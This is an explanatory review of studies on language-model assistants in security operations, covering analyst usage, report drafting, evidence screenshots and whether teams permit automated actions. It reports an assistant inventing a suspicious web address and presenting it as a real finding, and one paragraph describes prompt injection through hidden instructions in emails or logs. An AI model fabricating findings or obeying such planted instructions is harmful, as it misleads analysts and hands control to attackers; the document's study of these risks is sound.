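A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to a request. From 2023, security and operations teams used these models to explain commands, draft reports and investigate alerts. Unlike an index tuner, which does one job whose result its owner can measure, a language-model assistant can attempt almost any task that involves text and give fluent reasons for whatever it recommends. Those reasons may be false, because language models sometimes hallucinate, inventing facts that read just like true ones.

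Most of the evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts sort through alerts to find real attacks, much as Aaron did at his university in 2004. Analysts usually investigate systems that other people run, so their willingness to use an assistant doesn't show that an administrator would let one change a server.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 requests that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts were volunteers and used the model through a chat page. It could only explain and advise, because it had no access to the internet or to the company's internal systems. Company rules also barred analysts from giving it confidential data.

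Thirty-one percent of the requests were about commands. Analysts typically pasted in an unfamiliar command and asked what it did. Another 22 percent were for help with writing, such as rewording an incident description, and 11 percent were about code and scripts. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4 percent of requests. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to make the decision themselves.

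The 4 percent figure only weakly supports that conclusion. Judging by the phrasing, analysts wanted an explanation or definition in about half of all requests, and many of the others were about wording or code. GPT-4 also could not see the machine involved or find out who owned it, so analysts had little reason to ask it for a verdict. And they often got a judgement without asking for one, because the model tended to point out suspicious behaviour when it explained commands.

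The logs also show that thirteen analysts used the model for only a month or two. Nine of them gave no sign of frustration. One of the others stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another immediately after the model refused a request. But two analysts who kept using it for at least four months had also run into apparent errors. These numbers are small, and nobody asked the analysts for their reasons. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans a follow-up with two years of data and the analysts' own accounts.

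### An assistant that drafts the report

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that could search a team's systems. Two doctoral students built it to fit the job while working as analysts in a large university's security operations centre during 14 months of fieldwork. Six other analysts, chosen by managers for their experience, used it on 108 tickets (records of individual alerts) between late April and the end of July 2026. Three of them handled 100 of the tickets. The assistant ran on the centre's own hardware, mostly with a fairly small model, GLM-4.7-Flash.

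For a typical alert, the assistant checked the outside address against lists of known threats, searched the logs for the university machine that had contacted it, and traced that machine to its owner. It then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It could not block a machine, disable an account or close a ticket.

The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed. Analysts kept some or all of the text on 98 tickets (91 percent), but agreed with the verdict on only 72 (67 percent) and kept the recommendation on 74 (69 percent). On the other 34 tickets, they removed the recommended action and filed a report that called for none.

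| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept the recommendation | Analyst removed the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The 69 percent figure overstates how often analysts took the assistant's advice, because a benign verdict came with no action to reject. On the other 70 tickets, analysts removed the recommended action almost half the time, including two cases where it had already been taken. Those who removed an action usually kept nearly all the rest of the draft, so they believed the assistant's report of the facts but rejected its advice.

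The analysts often had information that the assistant lacked. The assistant labelled 15 tickets uncertain because a machine had contacted a Cloudflare tunnel, which can make a program on a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed all 15 as benign because students often set up such tunnels on a university network.

A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) described a similar problem. The manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. A newer model would make the same mistake unless somebody gave it the schedule, so this finding may outlast findings about what a particular model can do. The researchers interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025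 and April 2026. They included analysts, engineers and managers, mostly in western Europe, who used a mixture of public chatbots, privately hosted models and assistants built into security products.

When the university analysts changed the assistant's verdict, they nearly always made it less serious. They made it more serious on only two tickets, and the published counts imply that they accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets, and a false benign verdict means a missed attack. The study shows that experienced analysts will reject a false alarm, which is easier than noticing that an attack has been marked benign.

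### Explanations that people can check

At first the university analysts hardly used the assistant, trying it on three tickets in more than four weeks. Its drafts gave correct search results as text, but the analysts were unwilling to accept them, and one insisted on repeating the searches by hand. On 28 May the researchers added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, and analysts used it on another 105 tickets by the end of July. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90 percent of the reports on those tickets. In the last four weeks of the deployment, 48 percent of the centre's tickets went through the assistant.

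Banstola and colleagues attribute the change to easier checking. The timing fits that explanation, but the screenshots also saved work, because analysts had always attached such images to their own reports. Over the same period, the analysts were gaining experience with the assistant and could rewrite its standing instructions to suit their habits. The final report typically matched 98 percent of the draft when an analyst had written the instructions, compared with 70 percent under the original instructions. Convenience and trust may both have increased use, as they may have with Autopilot at Google.

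A screenshot proves that the assistant consulted a page, since a model that produces only text could not have drawn it, but the page may still be irrelevant. In one case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that shows users their internet address. The alert included, as background, a link to a page about malware that uses the same service. The assistant looked up the malware and reported it as if it were on the computer, although the same draft said that a search of the computer had found no match. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. A screenshot of the malware page would have been genuine and alarming, but it would not have been evidence that this computer was infected.

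*Log-Insight* (2026), written by the builders of a tool that suggests causes for outages, reports that site reliability engineers were at first hesitant to act on the tool's summaries during serious outages. Each summary therefore lists the figures behind its suggestions, which is another way to make claims checkable. In one example, a particular server's address appeared in 15.3 percent of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. The builders say that an engineer can confirm such a figure from the raw logs in under 30 seconds. This would show that the address is associated with the errors, but not that the server caused them, since the server might simply have received one customer's faulty requests.

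A fluent explanation without evidence of this kind can make a bad answer more dangerous. Many of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to give reasons and sources so that they could check an answer before relying on it. But one engineer had found that a model's reasoning could sound right even when its answer was wrong, and an analyst warned that models' citations were not always reliable. Such explanations add reading without adding evidence, and they may still make people more confident, as happened in the route-planning experiment when guidance made the task feel easier without reducing errors.

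At the university, the assistant once made up a suspicious web address that fitted the pattern described in the alert but appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The draft presented the address exactly like a real finding, and the analyst found out it was made up only by asking where it had come from.

### What people say and what they check

Thurner and colleagues asked interviewees to rate five risks of using language models, and overreliance ranked highest in almost every interview. Most interviewees wanted an assistant whose output a person would review. Yet a few admitted that they did not always check the output themselves, citing time pressure, tiredness and habit among their reasons. The true number may be higher, because security staff have good reason not to admit skipping checks.

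One manager predicted that reviews would gradually lapse, though the manager had not seen this happen. People would find that a model worked well, skip one review because it was easier, and then skip more, until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to that.

The university records do not show how carefully analysts checked the assistant's work. Analysts filed 35 of the 108 drafts word for word and sent the assistant a follow-up message on only 17 tickets. They may have read the evidence closely and found nothing to question, or they may have glanced at it. One analyst said they would need to see how the assistant reached its conclusions to trust it more. This analyst closed 39 tickets with it, half of them within eight minutes. The interface displayed each search, but there is no record of how much the analyst read.

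Self-reported time savings are also hard to confirm. Another analyst reported saving ten minutes a ticket. That analyst's median time with the assistant was about 21 minutes, compared with their own estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket by hand and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so the saving may have been real.

All but one of the 25 people Thurner and colleagues interviewed distrusted the companies that provide language models, mainly because of the sensitive data involved, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models. Many said that competition left their organisations little choice.

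Online discussions show a similar mix of complaints and growing use. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work, written between December 2022 and September 2025. The tools ranged from ChatGPT to specialised products such as Microsoft's Security Copilot. The researchers could not verify the posters' jobs, and Reddit users are probably keener on new technology than most security staff.

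Of the 58 posts with an opinion on reliability, 55 were negative, while 54 of the 64 on efficiency were positive. Among posts about adopting the tools, the share describing active use rose from 27 percent in the year ending September 2024 to 58 percent the next year, although the earlier figure is based on only 26 posts. People mostly adopted the tools for work they could check easily. Scripts and database queries made up 28 percent of the adopted uses, reports 26 percent, and sorting and responding to alerts 18 percent.

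Checking an assistant's work can also take more effort than the assistant saves. One poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting an assistant as dealing with incidents. In 20 posts, people said they or their employers had tried a product and decided against it, mainly because it worked poorly or cost too much. These posts do not show that a single surprise led anyone to switch a tool off.

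### Permission to act

There is little field evidence about assistants that can change systems. The university's assistant remained read-only even after analysts were using it on about half of the tickets. The researchers made it read-only so that a failed run could do no damage beyond a wasted investigation. The analysts had no automatic mode to choose, so the study cannot show whether becoming comfortable with an assistant's advice leads people to let it make changes.

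*ARGUS* (2026) tested an assistant that suggests causes and repairs for failures in Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The study interviewed six engineers from one company's on-call team about the assistant, and its trial used a test cluster and a single commercial model. The engineers verified each command before running the assistant's repairs, as Christine and Mike had done with their scripts.

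In the Reddit discussions, only five posts described assistants that handled whole classes of alerts on their own. One poster, who claimed to be a head of security, said their system could isolate computers and disable suspicious accounts. Another described a team that let a model deal with low-impact alerts and pass on only the unusual ones. A third said a model had cut the time for a first assessment from about 45 minutes to less than two, but the team still did not allow it to take action.

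The clearest account of automation in Thurner and colleagues' interviews came from the head of security at a company with more than 150,000 employees. The company had automated parts of its incident response, including the assessment of "impossible traveler" alerts, which occur when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Letting a tool assess these alerts gives it less authority than letting it lock accounts. Security chiefs in the study said they received too many alerts to manage without automation.

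An attacker can hide instructions in text that a language-model assistant will read, such as an email or a log entry, and the model may follow them. This risk, which hardly applies to an index tuner, gives security teams a reason to restrict assistants. Several interviewees raised it without being asked. An attacker gains more by taking control of an assistant that is allowed to do more, so a team could be satisfied with an assistant's everyday accuracy and still keep it read-only.

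Analysts in the study disagreed about automatic responses. One thought them too risky. Another argued that responding slowly was more dangerous, because if the model locked the wrong account, an administrator could unlock it the next day. This argument allows for some mistakes by the model, but, as with software updates, it depends on how easily someone can undo the action. It is weaker for isolating a critical server, which a manager in the same study warned could disrupt the business.
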